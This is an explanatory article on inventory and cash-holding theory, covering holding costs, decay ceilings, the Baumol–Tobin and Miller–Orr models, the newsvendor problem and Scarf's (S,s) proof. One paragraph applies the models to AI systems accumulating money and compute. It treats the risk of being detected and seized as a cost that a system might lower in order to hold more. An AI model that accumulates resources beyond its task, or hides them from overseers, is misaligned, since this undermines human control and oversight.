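# Holding costs as limits on stockpiles: inventory and storage models, and what they imply for AI resource accumulation

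## What it costs to hold a stock, and why that can limit its size

A stock is the quantity of a good, money or another resource that somebody holds at a given time, such as the flour in a pantry or the crude oil in a tank. Keeping a stock costs something even if nobody uses it. Flour goes stale, tanks need upkeep, and the money spent on the oil could have earned interest elsewhere. Economists call the total cost of keeping one unit for one period the holding cost, or carrying cost. Inventory theory, which is part of both economics and operations research, studies how large a stock is worth keeping at a given cost and when to replenish it.

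US manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers held goods worth $2.71 trillion at the end of March 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing and Trade Inventories and Sales* (2026). Figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Trade Sales Outpace Business Inventory Growth in September* put their stocks that September at 1.33 months of sales. *State of the Logistics Union 2026* (Gilmore, 2026), a summary of the logistics industry's annual report, gives the carrying cost of US inventories as 30.4% of the $2.40 trillion that US businesses spent on logistics in 2025. That is about $730 billion, very roughly a quarter of the value of the goods, though the cost and the value come from separate counts. Since firms pay this much and still keep more than a month's sales in stock, they must benefit from holding it.

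### Why anyone holds a stock

People often hold stock because supply and demand come at different times. A wheat field yields once a year but people eat bread every day, so somebody has to store grain between harvests. Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, retell the Genesis story of Joseph, who plans Egypt's grain stores around seven years of surplus and seven of famine. Demand can also be seasonal. A toy factory whose sales peak in December can build up toys all summer, which may well be cheaper than owning machines that stand idle for ten months.

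There is also a fixed cost of replenishing (K), which is the same whatever the amount bought. A trip to the supermarket, for example, takes an hour whether the shopper buys one tin or twenty. This makes large, infrequent purchases sensible, and the tins sit in the cupboard between trips. Shopkeepers don't know how many customers will come tomorrow or whether the lorry will arrive, so they keep a reserve against a stockout, a period in which the stock falls to zero. Some holders also expect the price to rise and keep goods off the market until it does.

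*Inventories*, an encyclopedia entry by Stanback and Whitin, sorts these reasons using John Maynard Keynes's names for the motives for holding cash. The transactions motive is to meet ordinary needs between top-ups, the precautionary motive is to guard against surprises, and the speculative motive is to wait for a better price. The entry also adopts the economist Ruth Mack's remark that stocks "buy efficiency", meaning that carrying goods costs the holder less than coping in some other way, such as using overtime or turning customers away. This matters for the size of a stock because each addition usually saves less than the one before. One box of candles sees a household through most power cuts, while a tenth helps only in a power cut longer than any the family can remember.

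### The parts of a holding cost

Textbooks list slightly different carrying costs. The list in *Operational Research* (2023) includes tied-up capital, storage, insurance, taxes, spoilage, and obsolescence. Four components make up nearly all of the total carrying cost.

Interest forgone (r) is the return the holder would have earned by investing the value of the stock elsewhere. A dealer who keeps a $20,000 car on the lot for a year, when safe investments pay 5%, gives up $1,000 even if the car does not deteriorate.

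The decay rate (d) is the share of a stock that spoils, wears out or becomes useless each period. Lettuce rots, and an unopened phone also decays in this sense once a newer model comes out. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951), one of the founding papers of modern inventory theory, grouped obsolescence with spoilage and leakage.

A storage fee (k) is a payment per unit stored, whatever the unit's price. The rent on a self-storage locker is the same for old magazines as for silver.

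The risk of loss (h) is the probability per period that somebody steals or seizes the stock, or that an accident destroys it. In 2008 US retailers were missing goods worth about 1.5% of sales, mostly because of theft by staff and shoplifters. Insurance lets an owner pay a regular premium instead of bearing this risk.

Interest, decay and expected loss all grow with the price of the thing held, while the storage fee does not. For a unit with price p, and as long as the rates are small, the holding cost per period is therefore close to

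c = (r + d + h)p + k.

If interest is 4% per period, decay is 3%, the chance of loss is 1% and the storage fee is 0.02, holding a unit worth 1 costs 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.10 per period.

The cost of storing grain, as a share of its price, varies widely by crop and year. *Annual Cost of Storing US Corn and Soybeans Since 1973* (Zulauf, Paulson and Janzen, 2025) adds the commercial storage charge for a year to the interest a farmer gives up by not selling at harvest, calculated as the October price times the one-year Treasury bill rate. Storing corn for a year cost on average 20% of its harvest price, and storing soybeans cost 11%. The storage charge per bushel is about the same for both crops, but a bushel of soybeans sells for about two and a half times as much, so the charge is a smaller share of its price. For corn, the cost ranged from 6% in 2012, when interest rates were low and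 storage firms competed for a crop reduced by drought, to 37% in 2024. A farmer who stored corn for a year at the 2024 cost needed the price to rise by more than a third to break even.

Against all this stands the yield (g) of a held unit, meaning what it earns or saves its holder per period. The holding cost minus the yield is the net holding cost, and if that is negative, holding pays for itself. Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, used much the same accounting in 1936 to compare assets. A house in use normally yields more than it costs to keep. Surplus wheat costs something to keep and yields next to nothing. Money yields no output, but having it to hand offers convenience and security, which Keynes called its liquidity premium, and it costs almost nothing to carry. (Keynes left interest out of carrying cost; it enters the comparison as the return on the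 rival asset.)

### The marginal rule

In every model of this family, a stock is worth enlarging as long as one more unit brings in more per period than it costs to hold, and the best size is where the two are equal. Arrow and colleagues stated the rule for an organisation facing random demand. The organisation weighs the marginal cost of buying and carrying another unit against the marginal expected utility of having it.

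Suppose a stock of x units is worth 10 ln x per period to its holder. Every doubling of the stock then adds the same amount, about 6.9, so a larger stock is always worth more, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. One more unit adds about 10/x per period and costs 0.1 per period to hold. Another unit is therefore worth holding at a stock of 50, where it adds about 0.2, but not at 200, where it adds about 0.05. The benefit and cost of another unit are equal at a stock of 100, where 10/x = 0.1.

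| Holding cost per unit | Stock worth holding | Total holding cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 36.1 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 59.1 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 82.1 |

The stock worth holding is 10 divided by the unit cost, so each tenfold fall in cost multiplies it by ten, and it grows without limit as the cost goes to zero. The third column shows that the holder spends the same 10 per period in every row, so the stock stops growing because the next unit would yield less than it costs to hold, not because the budget is tight. At 100 units and a cost of 0.1, the yield of the last unit just covers its holding cost, so its net holding cost is zero.

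Holding costs limit the size of a stock only if the cost per unit stays above zero and the benefit of an extra unit eventually falls below that cost. Either condition can fail. For example, Gouel, Ma and Stachurski (2023) point out in *Interest Rate Dynamics and Commodity Prices* that demand for inventories would be unbounded if interest rates were far enough below zero for long enough.

The rule changes little when demand is uncertain. Stanback and Whitin apply it to a newsboy who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many he can sell. Suppose a paper costs 60 cents, sells for a dollar and can be returned unsold for 20 cents. The last paper he buys earns 40 cents if it sells and loses 40 cents if it doesn't, so it is worth buying only if the chance of selling it is at least one half. If the refund rises to 50 cents, the loss falls to 10 cents and a one-in-five chance is enough, so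 he should buy more papers even though demand has not changed. The best number to stock therefore generally differs from average sales.

Keynes also distinguished goods from money by their carrying costs. A modest stock of a commodity is convenient for its users, but storage costs and wastage rise as the stock grows, and past some point adding to it only brings a loss. This doesn't happen with money, because its carrying cost is negligible. Some reformers of his day wanted to give money an artificial carrying cost by making banknotes expire unless holders paid to have them stamped at intervals, and Keynes thought they were on the right track.

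### The ceiling that decay sets

In the cases so far, the holder could have had a larger stock but chose not to. Decay also limits a stock mechanically, without any choice by the holder.

Suppose 10 units arrive each period, 5% of the existing stock spoils, and nobody uses any of it. Starting from nothing, the stock is 10 after the first delivery, then 9.5 + 10 = 19.5, then about 28.5. It grows by less each period because a larger stock loses more. At 200 units, the 10 units lost equal the 10 delivered, so the stock stops growing. In general, the ceiling is the inflow divided by the decay rate. In this example, the stock reaches half the ceiling in about 14 periods and nine tenths of it in about 45, but never exceeds it. A stock that started at 500 units would lose 25 in the first period and gain only 10, and would keep shrinking towards 200.

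Models of commodity markets use the same arithmetic. In Gouel and colleagues' model, the supply available in each period is what remains of last period's inventory after deterioration, plus new output. If consumption is zero and output is constant, the stock has the same ceiling.

Interest and storage fees make a stock more expensive to hold but do not shrink it, so they affect only the economic limit, while decay affects both limits. A holder who does not care about cost can ignore the economic limit but will still run into the mechanical one. A larger inflow or slower decay raises the mechanical limit. Increasing the inflow to 20 units a period would raise it to 400 units, and so would halving the decay rate.

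The lower of the two limits determines how large the stock can get. Suppose the earlier holder, with benefit 10 ln x, stores a good priced at 0.2 a unit, so that 5% decay costs 0.01 per unit per period, and there is no other holding cost. The marginal rule would justify a stock of 1,000. But with 10 units coming in each period, the stock never gets beyond 200, because at that size decay removes 10 units per period. If a storage fee raised the total holding cost to 0.1, the stock worth holding would drop to 100 and the ceiling would no longer matter.

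All of this assumes that the inflow does not depend on the size of the stock. A herd of cattle or an invested fortune adds to itself, and if it does so faster than it decays, this limit on its size disappears.

### Where the models come from

In 1913, Ford W. Harris worked out how much a firm with steady, known demand should order at a time, and his result is still in daily use. If demand is λ units per year, each order has a fixed cost K, and holding a unit for a year costs c, the cheapest order size is √(2Kλ/c). How much a holding cost limits a stock depends on what the stock is for. Dividing the holding cost by 100 makes Harris's order only 10 times larger, but it would make the stock in the 10 ln x example 100 times larger.

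Researchers began to include random demand in inventory models around 1950, and much of their work was aimed at military problems. Arrow and colleagues wrote their paper at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and derived both the best maximum stock and the best level at which to reorder. Economists soon treated cash in the same way, with the broker's fee as the fixed cost, though Francis Edgeworth had already analysed bank reserves as a precautionary stock in 1888. Arrow and colleagues set aside stocks held for an expected price rise, which were studied separately in work on commodity storage. *Storage Options and Endogenous Commodity Prices in Continuous Time* (Karimi, Salavati and Adibi, 2026) traces that work from Gustafson through Muth and Samuelson to Deaton and Laroque.

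Arrow and colleagues intended their theory to cover more than warehouses. They counted reserves of manpower and stand-by devices as inventories, and their "policymaker" could be a hospital as well as a firm. The theory is general enough to apply to AI too. Writers on AI safety have argued that a capable AI system would seek resources such as money and computing power almost whatever its final goal, since these help with nearly any goal (the thesis of instrumental convergence). That thesis concerns the benefit of resources, but how much a system would hold also depends on how quickly the benefit of another unit falls and on what the resources cost in upkeep, decay and the risk that somebody detects and seizes them. In the 10 ln x example, more is always useful, but the holder still stops at 100 units when each costs 0.1 to keep. With the same figures, a system that found a way to hold resources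 at a tenth of the cost would have reason to hold ten times as many.

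## Cash balances: the Baumol–Tobin model

Cash is about the simplest stock to model, since holding it costs little beyond the lost interest. William Baumol (1952) and James Tobin (1956) worked out how much cash someone should keep if they have steady bills to pay and can leave their money in an interest-bearing asset until they need it. Their result has the same form as Harris's rule for ordering goods, with yearly spending in place of demand.

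### The square-root rule

Suppose a household spends T a year in cash, at an even pace, out of an account that pays interest r. Each withdrawal costs K whatever its size, either as a fee or as the time the trip takes. If the household takes out W each time, it makes T/W withdrawals a year and pays KT/W for them. Its cash runs down evenly from W to zero and then jumps back to W, so it holds W/2 on average and forgoes rW/2 in interest. The yearly cost is

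KT/W + rW/2.

Adding one unit to W saves about KT/W² in withdrawal costs and adds r/2 in interest. The cost is lowest where these are equal, which gives

W = √(2KT/r)

and an average balance of W/2.

With spending of 12,000, a withdrawal cost of 2 and interest of 4%, the best withdrawal W is about 1,095. The household then goes to the bank about 11 times a year and holds 548 on average. It pays about 22 for withdrawals and forgoes about 22 in interest. The two costs are always equal at the best W, because multiplying both sides of KT/W² = r/2 by W gives KT/W = rW/2.

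| Size of withdrawal | Withdrawals a year | Withdrawal costs | Interest forgone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| 1,095 | 11 | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 6 | 80 | 86 |

The total cost changes slowly near its minimum. A household that withdrew twice the best amount each time would pay only a quarter more, about 11 a year, so it has little reason to get the amount exactly right.

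If the interest rate quadruples to 16%, the best withdrawal falls to 548 and the average balance halves to 274. Economists call this an interest elasticity of 1/2 (leaving out the minus sign), since a 1% rise in the rate lowers the balance by about half a percent. In the earlier 10 ln x example, the stock would have fallen to a quarter, because doubling the stock halves the benefit of another unit. Doubling the cash balance cuts that benefit to a quarter, so a smaller reduction in the balance makes the benefit equal the cost again.

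According to *The Transactions Demand for Cash* (2016), a set of slides on Baumol's article, Baumol assumed that people foresee their transactions perfectly, make them in a steady stream, and withdraw cash at regular intervals. Later authors dropped these assumptions one at a time.

### Paydays and whole numbers

Most economists of the time thought that the cash people need for everyday payments did not depend on the interest rate. Tobin (1956), in *The Interest-Elasticity of Transactions Demand For Cash*, set out to show that it does, and admitted in a footnote that he should have read Baumol's article first but had not. His agent receives a sum Y on payday and spends all of it evenly until the next one. In the meantime the agent can put part of the money into bonds, which earn interest but cannot pay for anything, at a fixed cost K for every purchase or sale. (Tobin also allowed for a cost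 proportional to the amount, in which case bonds are worth buying only if the agent can hold them long enough to earn it back.)

Baumol had assumed that withdrawals should be equal and evenly spaced, and Tobin proved it. The agent should buy all the bonds on payday, since waiting loses interest, and should sell none until the cash runs out. If the agent sells only once, a fraction t of the way through the period, the bonds must cover the remaining 1 − t of the spending. The interest earned is therefore proportional to t(1 − t), which is greatest at the halfway point. With several sales, the same calculation puts each sale date midway between its neighbours, so the dates are evenly spaced. Because spending is steady, the amounts are also equal.

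Tobin also required the number of transactions to be a whole number, whereas Baumol's formula has the household in the example making 10.95 withdrawals a year. Suppose the household receives its 12,000 once a year. An 11th transaction earns it another 2.18 in interest, and a 12th would earn only 1.82. Each transaction costs 2, so it stops at 11, with one purchase of bonds and ten sales. It spends its cash in eleven portions of 1,091, very close to Baumol's 1,095.

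The approximation fails badly if the household is paid monthly. It then gets 1,000 at a time, and the best it can do with one purchase and one sale is to invest half its pay for half the month. At 4% a year, this earns 0.83 and costs 4, so the household should buy no bonds and hold 500 in cash on average. It would invest only if the interest rate rose above 19.2%. Raising the rate from 4% to 16%, which halves the balance under the square-root rule, therefore has no effect. In general, bonds are not worth buying if K is more than Yr/8, where r is the interest rate per pay period.

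Tobin thought Baumol had missed this case because of how he counted costs. Baumol counted lost interest on all the cash held as a cost, as if the alternative were to keep every dollar invested until the instant of spending it, which would take infinitely many transactions. In Tobin's version, people with small sums to manage may ignore the interest rate, while those with large sums respond to it.

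### Random cash flows

A firm cannot usually foresee its receipts and payments as a salaried household can. In 1966 Merton Miller and Daniel Orr took the opposite extreme and let the firm's cash balance follow a random walk, in which it is as likely to rise as to fall each day. The best policy then has two limits. If the balance falls to the lower limit, say zero, the firm sells securities, and if it rises to the upper limit, the firm buys some. Either way it returns the balance to a level one third of the way up. Breaking Down Finance's *Miller-Orr model* puts the distance between the limits at

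3 × (3Kσ²/4r)^(1/3),

where σ² is the variance of the daily cash flow and r is the daily interest rate.

If a firm's daily cash flow has a standard deviation of 1,000, each transfer costs 20, and interest is 4% a year, the upper limit is about 15,500 and the average balance is about 6,900. At 16% interest, the average falls to about 4,300. The drop is 37%, rather than the 50% given by the square-root rule, because the interest elasticity is 1/3 instead of 1/2.

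The cube root comes from the random walk. Under steady spending, a withdrawal twice as large lasts twice as long. In a random walk, receipts and payments partly cancel, so the typical distance the balance moves grows only with the square root of time. Setting the limits twice as far apart therefore makes transfers a quarter as frequent. Since the cost of transfers falls with the square of the distance between the limits, the saving from widening them slightly falls with the cube. The best distance therefore varies with the cube root of K/r, and interest would have to rise eightfold to halve the balance.

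Most real cash flows lie between the two extremes. Frenkel and Jovanovic (1978), in *On Transactions and Precautionary Demand for Money*, combined steady spending with random fluctuations and kept only the lower limit. Their interest elasticity is 1/2 without randomness, which is the Baumol–Tobin case, and falls towards 1/4 as the random part comes to dominate, so the exponent depends on details of the cash flow. The random walk is also a doubtful description of many firms' cash flows. Van der Burg, Song and Tippett, in *A Hyperbolic Model of Optimal Cash Balances*, examined the quarterly balances of 100 large US corporations from 2006 to 2017 and found that about 60% of them did not fit the normal distribution that a random walk implies. Miller and Orr had conceded that managers have at least some control over their cash, so its movements are not purely random.

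### Why households withdraw cash before they run out

Households often withdraw cash before they run out, whereas in the Baumol–Tobin model they wait until they have none left. *Financial Innovation and the Transactions Demand for Cash* (Alvarez and Lippi, 2007) uses Bank of Italy surveys conducted between 1993 and 2004, each covering about 7,000 households. The average household still had about 0.4 times its average balance when it made a withdrawal. Households with a cash-machine card withdrew about 1.4 times their average balance at a time, while the model predicts twice.

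Alvarez and Lippi explain this with free withdrawals that arrive at random, as when someone happens to pass a cash machine that charges no fee and takes no real effort to use. Any other withdrawal costs K. The best policy is to top up to a fixed level at every free chance, even with cash still in hand, because this costs nothing and postpones the next paid withdrawal. If the cash runs out first, the household pays K and tops up to the same level. Since it can't know when the next free chance will come, it ends up with a precautionary reserve.

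The table applies their formulas to the household from the earlier example, leaving out inflation and discounting.

| Free chances a year | Balance after topping up | Withdrawals a year | Average balance at 4% | Cash left at withdrawal, as a share of the average | Average balance at 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,095 | 11 | 548 | 0 | 274 |
| 6 | 1,004 | 15 | 544 | 0.39 | 273 |
| 20 | 842 | 27 | 517 | 0.75 | 269 |

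Six free chances a year to withdraw cash are enough to produce roughly the reserve seen in Italy. The pattern of withdrawals changes a great deal, but the average balance hardly moves, and quadrupling the interest rate still cuts it by about half. This result depends on the free chances arriving at random. If the 20 free chances came at regular intervals, the household would never pay for a withdrawal. It would hold 300 on average, and its balance would not respond to the interest rate until the rate passed 13%.

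Alvarez and Lippi estimate from the surveys that households with a card had about 22 free chances a year to withdraw cash, and those without had 8. Any other withdrawal cost the equivalent of about €0.80 with a card and €1.70 without. These costs imply interest elasticities of 0.43 and 0.48, close to the 1/2 of the square-root rule. The elasticity with respect to cash spending is 0.56 for households with a card and 0.61 for those without, not far from 1/2.

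In the raw data, however, the elasticity of cash balances with respect to the interest rate is mostly about 0.05. Alvarez and Lippi think that two changes masked each other's effects. The average interest rate on Italian deposits fell from 6.1% in 1993 to 0.7% in 2004, which should have led people to hold much more cash. (The holding cost as a whole fell less, since it includes the chance of theft.) Over the same years the number of cash machines per resident doubled, and easier withdrawals should have led people to hold less. To see how large the distortion could be, they related the balances generated by their own model to the interest rate alone. The elasticity was 0.07 for households with a card and 0.04 for those without. When they also accounted for the ease of withdrawing, it rose to 0.44 and 0.48. Actual balances gave very similar results.

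This is weaker evidence for the square-root rule than it seems. Alvarez and Lippi inferred the ratio of withdrawal cost to holding cost from how people behaved, then multiplied it by the holding cost to get the withdrawal cost, which they did not observe. If a household ignored interest and never changed its habits, its estimated withdrawal cost would fall in proportion to the interest rate, and the elasticity would again come out near 1/2. There is some independent support, because the estimated costs are lower in provinces with more bank branches and cash machines, which the estimation did not use. But the correlations are modest, at about −0.27 for cash machines and −0.26 for branches among households without a card.

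Some households also don't fit the model, however many free chances they have. In 46% of the provinces and years, households without a card held on average less than half a typical withdrawal, which is below even the Baumol–Tobin figure. *The Demand of Liquid Assets with Uncertain Lumpy Expenditures* (Alvarez and Lippi, 2012) offers large, irregular purchases as an explanation. If someone withdraws 3,000 for a used car and spends it the same afternoon, the withdrawal is very large but adds almost nothing to their average balance. If they still had 100 in their wallet when they withdrew the money, the trip would also look like a precautionary withdrawal. Records of balances and withdrawals alone therefore can't separate free chances from large purchases, and both may contribute to the 0.4 found in Italy.

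### Later tests

Studies of firms give less support to the square-root rule. Mulligan (1997), in *The Demand for Money by Firms*, used data on 12,000 US firms from 1956 to 1992 and found an elasticity of cash with respect to sales of about 0.75. A firm with four times the sales of another thus held about 2.8 times as much cash, where the rule predicts twice as much. Cash still rose less than in proportion to sales, as the theory predicts. Mulligan also found that firms based in high-wage counties held more cash relative to their sales, which makes sense if K is largely the cost of staff time.

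Estimates for whole economies vary too much to determine the exponent. *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses* (2025) describes earlier work by Knell and Stix, who compared nearly 500 estimates of how the demand for money varies with income. They found that the elasticity was higher for broad measures of money, which include savings, than for narrow ones, and lower in the United States than in other rich countries.

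Cards have since let people pay without holding cash, and Alvarez and Lippi (2017) added this option to their model in *Cash burns*. If paid withdrawals are expensive enough, the best policy is to spend cash first and then pay by card until the next free chance to withdraw. In the simplest version, without randomness, the interest elasticity is then 2, so doubling the interest rate cuts the average cash balance to a quarter. People withdraw half as much each time and pay in cash for half as long. A holding cost therefore reduces a stock much more sharply when the holder has a substitute for it. At low interest rates, the same model has an elasticity of zero, because people use only their free withdrawals and never need the card.

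Even so, people still use cash. In the data that Alvarez and Lippi compare, it paid for about half of spending in Germany and Italy and slightly under a quarter in the United States. The typical person in the United States still had 0.7 times the average balance when making a withdrawal. *Dynamic Consumer Cash Inventory Model*, a 2025 Bank of Canada paper based on consumer surveys, reports that when access to cash worsens, some people use much less of it or give it up for digital payments while others change little, so an average over both groups would describe neither very well.

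Cirelli and Olafsson (2025), in *What Makes Depositors Tick*, test the model's logic more directly, though on bank deposits rather than banknotes. They studied Icelandic households that could move money between low-interest and high-interest accounts instantly and free of charge. With K at zero, these households would keep almost nothing in the low-interest account under the square-root rule. But most barely reacted when the gap between the rates changed. Wealthy households were about ten times as responsive as the average, which fits Tobin's point about large sums. Even so, standard models with adjustment costs overstated how sensitive households were. Perhaps the real fixed cost is the attention it takes to think about moving the money. The paper also reports survey evidence that people who know more about finance and inflation respond more.

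In the United States the pattern was the reverse. Argyle, Iverson and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Retail Deposit Balances*, followed 12 million accounts at 154 credit unions, where a tenth of the depositors held 70% of the money. Depositors with low balances responded to changes in interest rates, while those with high balances did not. The large accounts had typically grown through a single big inflow and were more likely to have a big withdrawal later. Such a balance may be the proceeds of a sale, held until they are used for something else, and a model that assumes steady spending explains little about it.

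### How tightly the holding cost limits the balance

Under the square-root rule, the balance is finite as long as the interest rate is above zero, but the limit is loose because the balance falls only with the square root of the holding cost. Cheaper replenishment also shrinks the balance. If the cost of a withdrawal fell from 2 to 0.50, the household in the example would hold half as much cash, just as it would if the interest rate quadrupled. A household that finds it harder to replenish its cash should hold more, even if the holding cost is unchanged.

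The balance also grows more slowly than spending. A hundred households like the one in the example hold about 54,800 in total, while a single buyer who spent as much as all of them combined and paid the same 2 per withdrawal would hold only about 5,500. With Mulligan's exponent of 0.75 instead of 1/2, the single buyer would hold about 17,300, still less than a third of the households' total.

As the interest rate approaches zero, the best withdrawal in Baumol's formula grows without limit. At 0.01% a year it is about 21,900, nearly two years' spending. Tobin's household could never hold that much, because it spends all its pay by the next payday. If it earns 1,000 a month, its average balance cannot exceed 500 at any interest rate, so at low rates income rather than the holding cost limits its cash.

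## Ordering under uncertain demand: (S,s) policies

Baumol's and Tobin's households know what they will spend, so they can let their cash run down to zero without running short. A shop has to order before it knows how much its customers will want. If it orders too much, it pays holding costs on the unsold goods, and if it orders too little, it loses sales. The best stock level depends on these two costs and on how widely demand varies.

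### One period: the newsvendor problem

Suppose a shop can stock up only once, before the customers arrive. Each unit left over at the end costs a storage fee k, and each unit it is short costs q, in lost profit or in the expense of a rush delivery. The shop has y units and is considering one more. If demand exceeds y, the extra unit saves q; otherwise it costs k. Writing F(y) for the probability that demand is no more than y, the unit is worth adding as long as q(1 − F(y)) exceeds kF(y). The best stock is therefore where

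F(y) = q/(q + k).

Inventory theorists call this fraction the critical ratio and the decision the newsvendor problem. The newsboy who gained or lost 40 cents on his last paper had a critical ratio of one half.

Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and each unit of unmet demand costs 9. The table gives the best stock level at different storage fees. The last column instead uses a distribution with the same mean in which demand is usually modest but occasionally very large. Under this distribution, the chance that demand exceeds y is (50/y)² for any y above 50.

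| Storage fee k | Critical ratio | Best stock, normal demand | Average left over, normal demand | Best stock, occasionally enormous demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 113 | 16 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 126 | 27 | 158 |
| 0.1 | 0.989 | 146 | 46 | 477 |

When demand is normally distributed, cutting the fee thirtyfold adds less than a third to the stock, although the amount left over nearly triples. Even at a fee of one millionth, the best stock would be only about 204 units, because very high demand is so rare. At k = 0 there is no finite optimum, because another unit costs nothing and always has some chance of being needed. If demand could never exceed 100, the shop would gain nothing from stocking more than 100 units, even with free storage. When demand is occasionally enormous, the same thirtyfold cut makes the best stock nearly five times as large, and the stock grows roughly with the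 square root of q/k, much like a Baumol–Tobin cash balance.

Before 1951, some writers on inventories simply picked an acceptable probability of running out. Arrow and colleagues objected that this choice implies an estimate of the damage a stockout does. A shop that accepts a one-in-ten chance of a stockout is acting as if a missing unit cost nine times as much as a leftover one. They suggested also checking a guess about the damage by working out the stockout risk it implies. For example, if demand is normally distributed, stock is measured in standard deviations of demand, and the penalty for a stockout is the same however large the shortage, then a penalty of 10 times the cost of one unit of stock implies a risk of about 5%, and a penalty of 100 times implies about 0.3%.

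### Adding a fixed cost

Now suppose that the shop already has some stock and that any order costs K = 20, whatever its size. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, with q = 9 and k = 1. The price of the goods drops out if the shop can return leftovers for what it paid and has to buy whatever it was short of anyway. With y units on the shelf, the expected cost of leftovers and shortages is

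y²/200 + 9(100 − y)²/200 = 45 + 0.05(y − 90)².

If the shop orders, it should raise its stock to S = 90, where this cost is lowest, and expect to pay 65 including the fee. A shop with 75 units expects to pay 56.25 if it does nothing, so it should not order. With 60 units, doing nothing would cost 90, so it should order 30. Ordering and doing nothing have the same expected cost at s = 70, where 0.05(y − 90)² equals the fee of 20. Under this (S,s) policy, the shop does nothing until its stock falls to s or below, then orders enough to raise it to S. If k rises to 3, the expected cost becomes 112.5 + 0.06(y − 75)², which lowers S to 75 and s to about 57.

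In a single period, the fixed cost doesn't affect S and only makes the shop let stocks fall lower before ordering. Over many periods it also raises S, because a larger order postpones the next fee. Arrow and colleagues worked out the multi-period case in 1951. *Economic theory and the world of practice*, a tribute to their model, says it added uncertainty and discounting to earlier inventory models. It calls this only a minor departure, but credits the model with opening up a wide range of new questions.

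In their worked example, demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one unit per period, a unit of stock costs c per period to hold, and every period with a stockout costs A. They found the best S for a given gap between the two levels. Choosing the gap to minimise the average cost as well gives

S − s = √(2K/c) and s = ln(A/c) − ln(1 + S − s).

The gap is exactly Harris's order size for a steady demand of one unit per period. The next table uses K = 8 and A = 200.

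| Holding cost c | Gap S − s | Reorder level s | Maximum stock S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 6.2 | 46.2 |

When the holding cost falls to a hundredth of its original value, the gap between s and S becomes ten times as wide, but the reorder level less than doubles. Cheaper storage therefore enlarges the stock mainly by making orders bigger. The reserve against a stockout grows only with the logarithm of A/c, and the wider gap limits that growth further because a shop that orders less often runs low less often.

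### Scarf's proof

Arrow and colleagues assumed a rule with two levels and looked for the best levels. In 1960 Herbert Scarf proved that no other kind of rule can beat the best (S,s) policy, as long as the expected cost of leftovers and shortages is a convex function of the stock. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Under this condition, for example, a rule that orders at very low stocks, waits at middling ones and orders again at higher ones can't be cheaper than the best (S,s) policy.

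The proof works backwards from the last period. Let L(y) be the expected cost of leftovers and shortages with y units after ordering, p the price of a unit, D the demand, and α the discount factor, which is the present value of one unit of cost paid a period later. Customers wait for goods that are out of stock, so stock can be negative. With n periods to go, having y units after ordering costs

G(y) = py + L(y) + αE[V(y − D)],

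where E is the average over possible demands and V(x) is the lowest cost of the remaining n − 1 periods, starting from a stock of x. A shop with x units compares G(x), the cost of not ordering, with K plus the lowest value of G at any higher stock. (It subtracts px either way, since it already owns x units.)

Without a fixed cost, the best policy follows from convexity alone. In the last period G is convex, so it has a single valley, and the shop should order up to the bottom of it. The resulting cost, before subtracting px, is flat to the left of that point and follows G to the right, so it is convex too. Subtracting px, averaging over demand and adding L all preserve convexity, so the same argument applies one period earlier, and so on back to the first period.

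A fixed cost makes the convexity argument fail at its first step. In the uniform-demand example, the lowest cost is 65 at any stock up to 70, because the shop orders, then falls to 45 at a stock of 90 and rises again. A straight line from the cost at 40 units to the cost at 90 has a height of 53 at 70 units, well below the actual cost of 65, so the function is not convex. As a result, G one period earlier could have several local minima. If it rose by more than K before falling to a later minimum, ordering would lower the total cost even at a stock far above s. The lecture notes *Applications of Finite Horizon MDPs* draw such a curve before explaining that it cannot occur.

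Scarf ruled it out with a weaker property, which he called K-convexity. A function f is K-convex if, for every x ≤ y and every λ between 0 and 1,

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)(f(y) + K).

If the right-hand end of the line is raised by K, the graph must stay on or below the raised line. In the example, the raised line from 40 to 90 units is horizontal at a height of 65 and touches the graph at 70 units. Only the right-hand end is raised because the shop can pay the fee to increase its stock but not to reduce it. *Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization (Fall 2023) Lecture 2A* (Russo, 2023) describes K-convexity using tangents instead: to the right of any point, the function can fall below its tangent at that point by at most K. When K = 0, this is ordinary convexity.

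An (S,s) rule follows from K-convexity if G is continuous and grows without limit in both directions. S is the stock that minimizes G, and s is the smallest stock at which G(s) = K + G(S).

- Between s and S, the raised line is level at K + G(S). G lies on or below it, so an order would save no more than the fee.
- For a stock x below s, draw the raised line from x to S. Its right-hand end has height G(s), and it must pass on or above the graph at s. Its left-hand end therefore cannot be lower than G(s), which means that G(x) is at least K + G(S) and ordering is worthwhile.
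- For a stock y above S, draw the raised line from S to any higher stock z. Neither end is higher than G(z) + K, so G(y) cannot exceed G(z) + K either, and moving to z would never repay the fee.

It remains to show that the lowest cost is again K-convex. Before we subtract px, the lowest cost is constant at G(s) for stocks below s and equals G from there on. If both ends of a raised line are on the same side of s, the property is immediate. Otherwise, the line starts at height G(s) and ends at G(y) + K, which is at least as high, so the line is never below the level part of the graph. To the right of s, the graph lies on or below the shorter raised line that starts at s, because G is K-convex. The longer line starts at the same height but further left, so between s and y it is at least as high as the shorter one.

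Subtracting px does not change this, because a linear term shifts the line and the graph equally. Averaging over demand preserves K-convexity. Multiplying by α gives αK-convexity, which implies K-convexity when α ≤ 1. Adding the convex function L and the linear term py also preserves K-convexity, so G is K-convex one period earlier and the argument repeats.

The levels can change with the number of periods left. In the uniform-demand example, without discounting, the shop should use S = 90 and s = 70 in the last period, but about S = 92 and s = 71.5 in the period before. Units left over from that earlier period can reduce the next order, so a slightly larger stock is worth holding.

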